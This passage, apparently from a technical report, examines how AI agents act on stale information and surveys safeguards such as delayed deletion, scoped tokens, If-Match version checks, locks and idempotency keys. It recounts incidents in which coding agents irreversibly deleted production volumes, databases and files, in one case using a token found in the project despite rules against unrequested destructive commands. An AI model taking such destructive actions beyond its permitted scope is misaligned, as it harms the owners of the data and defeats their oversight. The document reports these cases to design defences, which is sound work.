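| Delete a volume, with a grace period | The production service has lost its storage | Undo the deletion |
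| Delete files permanently | Live files are missing | Restore a backup, if one exists |

Checking after a permanent deletion can only show the agent how bad the damage is. In the Reddit case, the agent noticed its mistake without help and told the developer to stop and read its message, but the files were already gone. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes an unconfirmed case in which an agent recognised a runaway deletion within minutes and tried to stop it. By then, the solid-state drive had physically erased the freed space, and recovery software found the file names but only zeros for the contents.

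Two measures can make the check happen while the data can still be recovered. One is to delay permanent deletion. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from its dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with that delay he could probably have undone the deletion the same afternoon.

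The other safeguard is to act in small portions and check after each. If the 48,218 live files were spread evenly over the 614 junctions, a script that recounted them after its first junction would have stopped after losing about 79. The files may have been spread very unevenly, and the first junction could have led straight to the Git data, so this limits the expected damage but doesn't guarantee a small loss.

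A backup also needs checking before anyone depends on it. Grigorev had assumed his daily snapshots would survive the loss of the database, and he had never tested a full restoration. Now, about an hour after AWS makes its nightly backup, a program restores it to a new database and counts the rows in a table. He also keeps other backups outside Terraform's control, so a destroy command can't delete them.

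### Too much access, or too little checking

Many engineers mainly blame the permissions the agents had. The Daily WTF, a website about software mishaps, criticises both the unlimited power of PocketOS's token and the decision to store it where the agent could find it. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply says that users should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Grigorev takes a similar view of his own case in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, where he prioritises limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command.

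Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane had created his to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, or even a single environment, and that Crane's was the broadest type. He concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since a token limited to one project could still allow someone to delete that project's volumes.

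Restricting access is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. If the agent's token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume, whatever the agent believed about it. Instructions didn't prevent the deletion, although by Crane's account both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands that nobody had asked for.

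Restricting access works only if the boundary separates what the agent may delete from what it must not. Grigorev's duplicates and his production platform were in the same AWS account, so an agent with permission to remove the duplicates could also remove the platform. He is now considering separate accounts. The developer in the Reddit case needed an agent that could delete files, so only a barrier around the live folder, such as read-only access, would have protected it.

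Asking a person to confirm doesn't always help either. Grigorev read the agent's announcement that it would run `terraform destroy`, and he didn't object. He would probably have said yes to a prompt that asked only "Continue?", but one that named the course database might have stopped him, because it would have given him information that he and the agent both lacked. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the incident (dsr12, 2026) argues that Terraform separates planning from execution so that someone can read the plan first. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as those sent to the owner by text message or email.

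People make these mistakes too. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer wrote in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume, which held their production data. An employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Anyone who chose the wrong identifier faced the same risk, but an agent can find a token, choose an identifier and send the request before its user has read what it is doing.

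None of these accounts shows how common such errors are. Registries such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect cases that became public, and a deletion that an agent avoided by listing the volumes first isn't reported. To estimate a rate, researchers would need logs from many ordinary sessions, including those in which the agent checked first or guessed correctly.

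## Making the service refuse an outdated action

The request that deleted PocketOS's production volume contained only a command and an identifier, so Railway had nothing to compare with the volume's live state and carried out the deletion. A conditional write includes a condition for the service to check, such as "only if this record is still at version 7" or "only if the price is at most $600". The service tests the condition and makes the change in one step, so the state can't change in between. A check in the harness can only shorten the time between checking and acting.

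### A version tag in an HTTP request

HTTP, the protocol behind web pages and most programming interfaces, includes conditional writes. The most useful kind uses a header called If-Match, for which http.dev's *If-Match* cites section 13.1.1 of RFC 9110, the current standard. When a server sends a record, it can attach an ETag, a short tag that identifies the record's version. A program that later changes the record can put this tag in the If-Match header.

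Suppose an agent has to move a meeting in a shared calendar to three o'clock.

| Step | What happens | Version on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the meeting and receives the tag "v7" | v7 |
| 2 | A colleague moves the meeting to Thursday | v8 |
| 3 | The agent sends the new time with `If-Match: "v7"` | v8 |
| 4 | The server finds that the tags differ, changes nothing and returns `412 Precondition Failed` | v8 |

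If the agent had sent the whole record back without the header, the server would have accepted it and overwritten the colleague's change. An earlier edition of the standard, edited by Fielding, calls this the "lost update" problem and recommends conditional requests to prevent it.

The server must compare the tags and make the change as one atomic step. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) extends this rule to everything that can change the record, including background jobs and administrators' tools. If a nightly job changes a price without changing the tag, an agent's old tag still matches and the server accepts an outdated action. The profile is a proposal that builds on RFC 9110 but isn't a standard.

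A related header, `If-None-Match: *`, lets a program create something only if nothing exists under that name. It protects an agent that never checked for an existing file from overwriting one.

Servers usually treat these headers as optional. Infusionsoft, a software company, says in its design guidelines that services should accept an update without a tag, so the last write wins, but may require one. Jurkovikj proposes requiring the tag for protected records and returning the error `428 Precondition Required` when a request lacks it.

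### Optimistic concurrency control

Databases have long used the same method, called optimistic concurrency control. A program reads the data it needs without locking anything and works out its change. When the program tries to commit, the database checks whether that data is still current. If it isn't, the program has to start again. The method is called optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare enough that occasional restarts take less time than making every program wait for locks.

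For a single record, the check fits into the command that makes the change:

`UPDATE meetings SET time = '15:00', version = 8 WHERE id = 12 AND version = 7`

After the colleague's edit, no row has both that id and version 7, so the database changes nothing. When no rows change, the server can return the 412 response.

This suits agents because other people can keep using the calendar during the seconds the model takes to plan. The check also adds almost no delay. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 0.10 milliseconds for a version check in PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

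### Where the tag comes from

Google Calendar and Microsoft's Graph interface both send a version tag with every event. If the tag is sent back with an edit, the calendar can check whether the event has changed since the agent read it. But according to *The Dual-Writer Race* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, the software between the model and the calendar may discard the tag or never send it back, in which case the calendar accepts whatever the agent sends.

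The harness should keep the tag instead of relying on the model to copy it. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models. When the check used the version number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number the harness had recorded.

Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. For example, a model that has seen version 17 might write 18. If somebody then changes the record and raises it to version 18, the check passes and the service accepts an outdated write. Many services use long, irregular tags instead of counting upwards. A mistake in copying one of these tags would nearly always cause a needless refusal, which does less harm than an outdated write.

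A harness can also defeat the check by fetching the newest tag just before sending. If the model planned its change from v7 and the harness attaches the tag for v8, the server accepts the change. Jurkovikj's draft therefore requires the tag of the state on which the client based its change. The client doesn't have to reread the record first, because the server checks whether that state is still current.

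### Sending the user's condition

Like the digest in the proposed browser check, a version check would refuse the ticket at $450 as well as at $700. The agent could instead send the user's condition as part of the order: one ticket, at most $600. The seller's server compares the limit with the price at the moment of sale. At $700 it refuses, and at $450 it sells the ticket for $450. Investors use limit orders on stock exchanges in the same way. In the earlier notation, with v(s) for the record's version, the two checks are

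version check: v(s_u) = v(s_c)

condition check: R(s_u) is true.

The version check is safe whenever the agent's reason for acting depends only on that record, but it is stricter than necessary. The condition check goes further than the browser precondition that Jiang and colleagues propose, because it tests the price in the seller's own records.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) applies this distinction to an agent about to refund a customer 80, under a manager's limit of about 100. If the limit drops to 90, the record has a new version but the refund can still go ahead. If the limit drops to 50, or somebody has already issued the refund, the software blocks the agent's refund. A version change is therefore a reason to check what changed, and the agent doesn't have to discard its plan each time.

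Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file, promoting a data snapshot and granting someone access. In most trials, a second program changed the data between the agent's check and its write. About half of those changes made the action unsafe, and the rest were harmless. The first and last columns of figures give percentages of all 3,520 decisions per method, and the middle column gives percentages of the 1,600 decisions with a harmless change.

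| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Read again, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Version check | 0 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Condition check | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |

A completion counts as safe even if the other program produced the valid result, so the condition check can score higher than writing without a check.

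The 80% comes from the choice of test cases, because four in five of the harmless changes touched the record itself, and a version check blocks the agent's action after any such change. In a separate test, sixteen programs made changes at random times while the agents paused for 0.3 seconds. The version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven tenths were. The rate of needless blocks therefore depends on how often people edit the record for reasons that don't concern the agent.

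In the table, rereading before a separate write did as badly as no check only because the change always came between the read and the write. When the timing was random, rereading let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. If a service has no conditional write, it is still worth having code reread the state milliseconds before acting, to guard against ordinary changes.

The condition check covers only what somebody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself. If a ticket seller kept the price at $500 but made the ticket non-refundable, an order with a $600 limit would still go through, while a version check would stop it. For a rare and expensive commit whose terms nobody has listed in full, the version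 check may be worth the extra refusals. An order for a ticket whose price changes every minute needs a limit, preferably on the total including fees.

### What the agent does after a refusal

After a 412 response, the agent should reconsider its decision. http.dev describes the usual procedure as fetching the record again, reapplying the change to the current version and sending it with the new tag. An agent also has to check whether the change still makes sense before reapplying it. If it only swaps the old tag for the new one, the version check will accept the same bad action on the second attempt, though a condition check would refuse it again.

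Zheng and colleagues tested how the information in a refusal affects whether a model repeats the blocked action. They asked four small models what to do next after 1,839 blocked actions, none of which were safe to repeat. The models chose to repeat the action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and received a copy of the record that could be out of date. With the current record, the rate fell to 26.6%. It was 5.2% when they received the current record and a message that a precondition had failed, and 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and the value found. The rate for one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 96.5% to 4.6%.

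Larger models may need less help, but a clear refusal takes little effort to provide, and "Price is $700, limit is $600" is more useful than an error code alone. The web article *412 Precondition Failed* notes that a client can also ask the service to include the current record in the refusal, which saves a separate request.

### Locks and reservations

A lock prevents other programs from changing a record, instead of detecting the change. In one variant of the PostgreSQL test, the agent's transaction locked the record before checking it, so the other program had to wait until the agent finished writing. This variant had no unsafe writes and the highest rate of safe completions, 89.8%.

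The lock lasted only a moment because the model had already decided what to do. If the harness took the lock before the model started planning, everyone else would have to wait for the model, and a crashed agent could hold them up until the lock expired. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) explains that when agents share resources, locks around individual tool calls don't cover the planning between a read and a write, while a lock around the whole workflow also delays unrelated work.

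Reservations are a practical compromise. An airline might hold a seat at $500 for twenty minutes. During that time, nobody else can buy the seat and the price can't rise, so the agent can compare hotels or ask its user. The airline still has to check at the time of purchase that the hold hasn't expired, since the agent may take longer than it expected. Holds can also lose the airline sales, because an agent that compares ten flights by reserving a seat on each keeps nine seats from other customers.

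Terraform, the infrastructure tool from the DataTalks.Club incident, also uses a lock. HashiCorp's *Terraform now ignores terraform.tfstate file starting with v1.1.7* explains that the lock keeps several users from writing to the state file at the same time. But it doesn't stop someone from waiting until the lock is free and then applying a plan from the day before.

### Previews and saved plans

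Terraform has a second check for that case. It can save a plan that lists everything it would create, change or delete, so that someone can review the plan before Terraform applies it. Another participant in kansberry's HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains how Terraform checks whether a saved plan is still usable.

Each snapshot of the state file contains a serial number, which goes up with each new snapshot, and a lineage, which is an identifier that stays the same throughout a series of snapshots. The saved plan includes both values from the snapshot Terraform used to create it. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest snapshot and compares its values with those in the plan. If either value differs, Terraform refuses to apply the plan. A different serial number produces the error "Saved plan is stale", and a different lineage produces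 a separate error.

This version check covers the whole state file, so a change to one server also invalidates a saved plan for another. It can also miss changes, because the serial number belongs to Terraform's record of the infrastructure. HashiCorp describes how Terraform detects changes that people make outside it and updates the state file to match. Until then, someone could resize a server through the cloud provider's website without changing the serial number, and an older plan would still pass the check. The check also would not have caught the swapped state file at DataTalks.Club if the agent had made its plan after the swap.

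A preview of an agent's action can both describe the effect and check the live state. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and an application. Before a risky action, the agent can request a preview, which returns a summary of the expected impact and a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, the request and that impact. If the application's policy requires a preview, the server refuses any later request whose hash doesn't match. This prevents a model from getting approval for one request and then carrying out a slightly different one.

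A person may take hours to approve an action, though, and the data can change in the meantime. An optional part of the protocol therefore adds a second hash,

w = H(C(W(t, x))),

where W(t, x) returns the relevant live state for tool t and request x, C puts it into a standard format, and H is the hash function. The server computes w again when the action is due and refuses if it has changed. The agent must then request a new preview and a new approval. As with any condition, the result depends on what W includes. If W leaves out the price, w stays the same when the price rises. The server also has to compute w and make the change atomically, or a small gap returns.

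### Idempotency keys

Sometimes an agent orders a ticket and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it sends the order again, the user may end up with two tickets. To prevent this, the client attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the order and uses the same one when it retries.

*Module adcp.server.idempotency*, the documentation for an advertising protocol called Ad Context Protocol, describes a server that stores the response, an expiry time and a hash of the request for each client and key. If the same request arrives again before the expiry time, the server returns the stored response without running the order again. A different request with the same key causes a conflict error.

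The key doesn't protect against a stale price. When the order first arrives, its key is new, and the server will sell at $700 unless the order also includes a limit.

Idempotency keys and version checks work well together. Suppose the server accepts the agent's change to the meeting and raises the version from v7 to v8, but the reply gets lost. The agent retries with v7 and receives a 412, as if someone else had changed the meeting. A server that looks up the idempotency key before checking the version will return the original success message instead. The harness has to create one key per intended action. If it creates a new key each time the model calls the tool, the server will treat an order retried after a timeout as a separate purchase.

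### Decisions that depend on two records

A version check covers only the record that the request names. Suppose a company account must always have at least one administrator, and Anna and Ben are the only two. One agent has to remove Anna's rights if another administrator would remain, and a second agent has to do the same for Ben.

| Event | Anna's record | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read both records | Administrator, v3 | Administrator, v5 |
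| The first agent changes Anna's record with `If-Match: "v3"` | No rights, v4 | Administrator, v5 |
| The second agent changes Ben's record with `If-Match: "v5"` | No rights, v4 | No rights, v6 |

Both requests pass their checks because nobody else has changed the record each one targets, but together they leave the account with no administrator. Database researchers call this write skew, which happens when two transactions read the same data, change different parts of it, and in combination break a rule that neither would have broken alone.

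Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent deletes a file that nothing refers to while another program adds a reference to it in a separate table. Neither the version check nor the condition check on the file's record detected the reference. They then changed the delete command to run only if no reference existed. This worked if the other program had already committed its reference. If the two operations overlapped, the database could evaluate the condition on a snapshot from before that commit, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials.

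Having both programs lock the file's record first solved the problem. The deletion then waited for the other program to finish, checked for references and stopped. The median time for a deletion without a conflict rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But every program that adds references has to take the same lock, because one that doesn't could again add a reference between the check and the deletion.

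A database can also detect dangerous combinations of transactions automatically. PostgreSQL does this at its strictest setting, SERIALIZABLE, and cancels one of the conflicting transactions. This protection doesn't cover the agent's earlier look at the two administrators, because that happened outside the transaction. Code has to read both records again inside the transaction and test the rule there. Over HTTP, a service can put both records under a single tag, which follows Jurkovikj's requirement that a tag cover all the state that could make the change wrong. This causes more refusals, since an edit to either record invalidates the tag.

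Some decisions also depend on facts outside any one database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a stock count, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The issuer may revoke the certificate after the agent reads it, without any change to the file. He and Yu propose a system that keeps each of these facts valid, or has its owner guarantee it, until the purchase is final. Their prototype stopped every error they introduced in their tests and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. The system requires the certificate issuer and everyone else involved to take part, which is realistic inside one company but much less so between an agent and an unrelated shop.

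### Transactions across several services

A holiday booking involves an airline, a hotel and a car rental firm, which share no database that could accept or refuse all three bookings together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating such a sequence of steps as one transaction, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions.

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts the steps by whether they can be undone. It makes the reservations immediately, since it can cancel them later, but holds back the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, or a fact the agent read is out of date, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

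Atomix detects changes through the adapters around its tools. If someone changes a booking on the airline's own website, that change doesn't pass through an adapter, so only a check by the airline could catch it. The airline may also charge a fee for cancelling.

### Services that offer no conditions

Many websites offer an agent only the interface that human visitors use, and a "Buy" button has no field for a price limit. Often, programming interfaces don't accept such conditions either, or the tools built on them leave the conditions out.

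The main protocol for connecting models to tools doesn't yet fill this gap. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) adds a field called ttlMs to lists and stored resources, which sets how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat the result as fresh. The announcement presents this as a way to avoid unnecessary requests. As with expiry dates for stored facts, a price can still change before the time is up. The list of changes includes no standard way for a tool call to name the version it relies on, but developers can add one by giving a tool an argument such as "expected_version" or "maximum_price" and having the service check it. The revision also recommends that servers pass explicit handles from one call to the next, and a reservation number would fit that pattern.

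Without help from the service, the harness can only look for risky sequences and shorten the gap between the check and the action. In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong tested three such countermeasures with GPT-4o on TOCTOU-Bench, where 56 of the 66 tasks contain a possible race. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls their work the first dedicated study of the problem in agents built on language models.

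The first method rewrote the user's request so that the model would plan fewer separate checks and actions, or check again right before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest the reduction was small because the requests were already so specific that the model had little choice of tools. Another likely reason is that rewording a request can't add an atomic operation that the tools lack.

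The second was a monitor meant to halt the agent at any ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use, such as reading a calendar and then creating an event. GPT-4o labelled these pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Evidently, the descriptions alone aren't enough to tell whether a particular task relies on the first result.

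The third, the fused tools described earlier, had by far the largest effect, cutting the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five across 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. They may have counted only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, the fall could mean that the monitor flagged fewer runs, without showing that fewer were vulnerable.

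The fused tools would protect the agent better if the service ran them. A "book if free" operation on the calendar's server could check the slot and reserve it atomically, whereas a fused tool in the harness still sends one request to read and another to write, so someone else could take the slot between the two.

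## When to look again and how long to wait

Checking a page again takes much less time when code does it than when the model does. The page check by Jiang and colleagues added less than 0.05 seconds per turn. In the OSWorld runs of Su and colleagues, the times and prices for the larger model imply that one model call took about 16 seconds and cost about 0.07 cents. Few users would mind the price, but an extra call before every action would make a task take about 70% longer, and every new observation also adds text to the context. An agent therefore needs some way to decide when another look is worth the extra time and text.

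### Weighing the cost of a look against the risk

By the earlier formula, an observation of age g is stale with probability 1 − e^(−λg), where λ is the average rate of relevant changes per second. Let g be the age of the current observation when the action takes effect, and g′ the age of a new observation at that moment if the agent looks once more. If acting on a stale observation causes a loss L and the look costs c, looking again is worthwhile when

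(e^(−λg′) − e^(−λg)) · L > c.

The part in brackets is the reduction in the chance of acting on a stale observation. If the ticket price changes once a minute on average, an observation that is ten seconds old has about a 0.15 chance of being stale. Rereading the price 0.13 seconds before the click removes nearly all of that chance. With $100 at stake, rereading saves about $15 on average and costs almost nothing.

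If the model itself checks again and spends another ten seconds studying the new screenshot before it acts, g′ equals g and the second look doesn't lower the risk. To reduce the risk from changes within a single turn, either code has to make the last comparison or the model has to answer faster. A second look by the model does help when its information is older. If a calendar changes once an hour on average and the agent read it ten minutes ago, reading it again and deciding within ten seconds cuts the risk from about 15% to 0.3%.

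Under this rule, some actions don't need a check. If a click opens the wrong article and the agent needs one extra turn to go back, L is about one turn. A check that also takes a full turn would use more time than it saves on average, because the reduction is always less than 1.

All this assumes that changes arrive at a constant rate and independently of what the agent does. Real changes often come in bursts, for example in the last minute of an auction or just after the agent's own click. The rule also assumes that someone knows λ and L, that the first observation was correct, and that a new observation would reveal any relevant change.

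These assumptions matter most before an irreversible action. Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume that it found unused ten minutes ago, and that such a volume comes into use once a month on average. The chance that the volume has come into use since then is only about 0.02%, but if deleting it would then cost $50,000, a fresh query is worth up to about $12. The true value is probably higher, because a fresh query can also catch a mistake in the first observation or a state that the agent never inspected, and the formula leaves out both. If the estimate of λ is wrong, the agent may learn this only from a bad deletion, which it can't undo.

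*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a planner that keeps facts the agent has observed separate from beliefs it has only predicted. The planner may use a confident prediction to discard unpromising plans, but it commits to a plan only after observing the plan's preconditions. In two simulated worlds, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, its success rate was competitive with that of strong agents, and it needed fewer rounds of replanning.

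### How much a page changes between steps

Many web agents send the model the whole page at every step. Kwon and Lee (2026) argue in *Region4Web* that most of this is repetition. They analysed Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. Of the transitions from one action to the next, 22% led to a new page. For the rest, they measured the share of page elements that the action had added or removed. The share was zero in 52.9% of these transitions, below 5% in 74.4%, and above 90% in only 2.5%.

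An agent that skips three looks out of four because of these figures could miss important changes. An average page in the collection had 2,473 elements, so a 5% change is more than 120 elements. A confirmation dialog or a new insurance button is much smaller. The measure also leaves out changes to the text of an existing element, such as a price. Because Kwon and Lee compared stored snapshots to study the effects of actions, their results don't measure how often a page changes for other reasons while a model is generating its next action.

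Their own system, PageDigest, also checks the page at every step. When the agent enters a new page, small models divide it into regions, such as a search form or a product card, and describe the purpose of each. The agent's main model selects the regions that matter for the task and receives those in full, with only a short description of the others. At every later step on the page, code compares the current accessibility tree with the one from when the agent arrived, and the model receives the updated elements. The system divides the page into regions again only when the address changes.

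On the 812 tasks of WebArena, this shortened the average observation across four models by 43%, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens, and raised the average success rate by 2.3 percentage points. The agent could also ask for the whole page, and with GPT-5.1 it did so in 38.1% of tasks, so the initial selection may often have been insufficient. Kwon and Lee examined 50 failed runs and traced none of the failures to the code that tracks changes. These results support sending the model less text while code still reads the page at every step.

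### Looking again only after a signal

In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) propose that the model should also look less often. They point out that an accessibility tree is often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens long, while the next action may depend on a single fact, such as an empty email field. They think rereading the whole tree buries the user's goal under irrelevant text, which makes the agent repeat itself or drift towards a different goal.

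In their design, one model call reads the whole page and returns only the elements that matter for the task, each with a selector. The main model plans several actions from this short list, and the harness carries them out one after another. After each action, code checks for four signals:

- the page has a new address
- a new interactive element has appeared, such as a menu or dialog
- the action failed or timed out
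- something other than the agent's action changed the page, such as a cookie banner on a timer

If there is no signal, the agent takes the next action immediately. Otherwise, a model reads the page again and the main model makes a new plan. Gaur and Lane give the invented example of buying headphones, which takes 12 actions and six page readings. They say they haven't run any experiments.

They also list changes that the signals can miss. A script may update a price with no visible sign, a product may sell out without changing the DOM, or a form may display an error message inside an existing element. The agent can also choose "Software" from a menu when the task requires "Hardware". The click works and the page looks normal, so the signals don't reveal the mistake. For form fields, Gaur and Lane suggest comparing the value in the field with the planned one, although on some sites the value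 in the DOM differs from the one the application has stored.

The design may miss a silent price update, depending on how broadly a developer defines the fourth signal. A MutationObserver would record the new text, but if every recorded change counted as a signal, a live ticker would trigger a new reading after almost every action. The code would also have to work out which changes the agent had caused, which is difficult when a click on "Add to cart" leads to several updates over the next few seconds. Code in the browser can't detect that a product has sold out if the change appears only in the seller's database.

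When an agent plans several actions at once, they run without a model call in between, so the page has less time to change between them. But the last action relies on the oldest information. If that action is a purchase, the harness should reread the price first, even without a signal that the page has changed.

### Which fact to check first

Some agents keep a list of beliefs about several systems and can't afford to check them all. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe for choosing among them. Before each action, it gives every belief i a score

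ρ = c + d + s + u.

Here c is the belief's importance for the task, d is how directly the planned action depends on it, s is how long ago it was last checked, and u is the agent's stated uncertainty about it. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and s reaches 1 after ten steps. If the highest score is above a threshold and the agent has checks left, it looks up the true value of the belief with that score and plans again. Each check takes one step that the agent could have used for the task.

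Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three simulated worlds. One has tools that depend on each other and change state. The other two are spatial, with objects that move and routes that open and close. The main measure was the share of the agent's beliefs that were correct at the end. In the tool world, this was 43.1% with EnvProbe and 31.3% with checks at regular intervals. In the spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

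They then removed parts of the score in the tool world.

| Score used to choose checks | Beliefs correct at the end |
|---|---|
| All four parts | 43.1% |
| Without importance | 27.1% |
| Without dependence on the planned action | 31.0% |
| Without age | 40.5% |
| Without stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Importance and dependence only | 49.1% |

The age of a belief contributed little, and the model's stated uncertainty made the final beliefs less accurate. A method that checks only what the model doubts will miss false beliefs the model is confident about. But removing the uncertainty term lowered the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%, even though the final beliefs were more accurate.

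Song and Cai explain this trade-off with a bound. Suppose an agent has H steps and spends P of them on checks. If it needs K useful actions to succeed, and each action has at most a chance η of being useful, then

chance of success ≤ η(H − P) / K.

With 20 steps, ten useful actions needed and η = 0.6, the upper bound on the success rate is 100% with no checks and 72% with eight. Checking can still help if it raises η enough to make up for the steps it uses.

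Several results are hard to interpret. The only figure for an agent that never checked is 38.7% in the spatial worlds, which is higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%. Another method is listed at 35.2% in one comparison and 30.3% in the next, so the 38.7% and 34.1% may come from different sets of runs. In the tool world, none of EnvProbe's checks counted as correcting a false belief, although the beliefs ended up more accurate than with regular checks. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scoring. The experiments therefore give only weak evidence that EnvProbe works better than never checking.

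The cost rule suggests that EnvProbe's score should multiply harm by likelihood instead of adding its parts together. Importance and dependence indicate how much harm an error would do, while age and uncertainty indicate how likely one is. Expected loss is the product of the two. Because EnvProbe adds them, a crucial fact can get a high score even if the agent checked it a moment ago. In the version without age and uncertainty, nothing in the score falls after a check, so the agent could check the same fact repeatedly until it chooses a different action or uses up its budget. That is a good reason to keep age in the score, even though removing it did little harm in the test.

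### Looking before the page is ready

An agent can also look too soon. For example, it clicks "Search", and the harness takes a screenshot half a second later, before the results have loaded. The model may conclude that there are no results, or plan a click on a button that is about to move.

Most harnesses wait for a fixed time after every action. Su and colleagues found that the waits in the official agent scripts for OSWorld range from 0 to 10 seconds. They also measured how long the screen took to settle after an action. The median was 1.22 seconds and the mean 2.14, but one action in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds. A fixed wait long enough for 99% of actions would add more than seven minutes to a 29-step task, although the screens would take only about one minute in total to settle.

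If T is the time the screen needs, w the fixed wait and k the cost of looking too early, the expected cost per step is

E[max(w − T, 0)] + k · Pr(T > w).

A longer wait increases the first term, wasted time, and reduces the second, the risk of an unfinished screen. If every screen took the same time to be ready, a fixed wait of that length would be ideal. The more T varies, the more an agent gains by detecting when the screen is ready.

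A common alternative is to wait until the browser reports that a page has loaded. This works when a click opens a new page, but many sites replace only part of the current one, which the browser doesn't report as a page load. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the harness wait until the network is idle. The software intercepts the two standard functions that scripts use to request data, XMLHttpRequest and fetch, and counts the requests still in progress. The harness takes the next observation once the count has stayed at zero for a set period, such as 500 milliseconds. If a time limit passes first, it returns an explicit error, which warns the agent that the page may be incomplete.

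This tracks the cause of many late updates, but it isn't a complete test of readiness. A page can take another second to draw a chart after its data arrives. Some sites receive updates over a permanent connection, which neither of the two functions handles. A dashboard that requests new figures every 400 milliseconds would never be idle for 500 milliseconds, so every action would end in an error. The idle period also adds half a second to each step on a page that was ready immediately.

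GPT-4o solved 43.3% of a set of GitLab tasks in WEBSERV and 10.0% in the original WebArena environment. But WEBSERV also changes how the agent sees pages and acts on them, and Lu and colleagues didn't test the waiting rule separately. They also didn't run large-scale tests on live commercial sites.

An agent that works from screenshots can wait until the pixels stop changing, but a page may pause while it loads. A blank results area looks as still as a finished page with no results. A clock or a blinking cursor may also keep moving long after everything else is ready.

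### NightWatch: a small model that watches the screen

Su and colleagues built NightWatch to handle both errors, looking too early and acting too late. It adds a second model with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to check the screen repeatedly while the main model works. The small model outputs a probability for each answer to a fixed set of questions about the screen, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. It doesn't choose actions. Code compares the probabilities with thresholds to determine whether to intervene.

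The software captures the screen ten times a second. It calls the small model when a noticeable part of the picture has changed, and also at regular intervals so that it doesn't miss a motionless loading screen. Three interventions are possible.

| Intervention | When it can happen | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the main model is reasoning | A new dialog, an error or a different page, with probability of at least 0.5 | Cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen |
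| Void | Just before the action | The target is missing, covered or changed, or there is a new dialog, with probability of at least 0.8 | Discards the action and starts again |
| Wake | After the action | No noticeable change for 0.3 seconds, "settled" at 0.99 or more and "loading" below 0.5 | Ends the wait and takes the next observation |

In one test, the agent had to click the colour swatch that matched a target. It chose cyan, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The small model gave a probability of 0.97 that the target was no longer there, so the harness discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. The agent looked again and chose correctly.

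Su and colleagues used recordings of an agent working on 360 practice tasks to teach the small model when a screen is finished. They labelled a moment as settled if no noticeable change followed within a second. The model therefore learned from what happened after each moment, unlike a rule that only measures how long a screen has been still. In a validation test just after actions with no visible effect, the model would have ended the wait on 183 of 196 finished screens and too early at only 1 of 201 moments. But a screen that stayed still for two seconds and then changed would also have been labelled as settled, so longer pauses remain a weakness.

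### Time saved on mostly static screens

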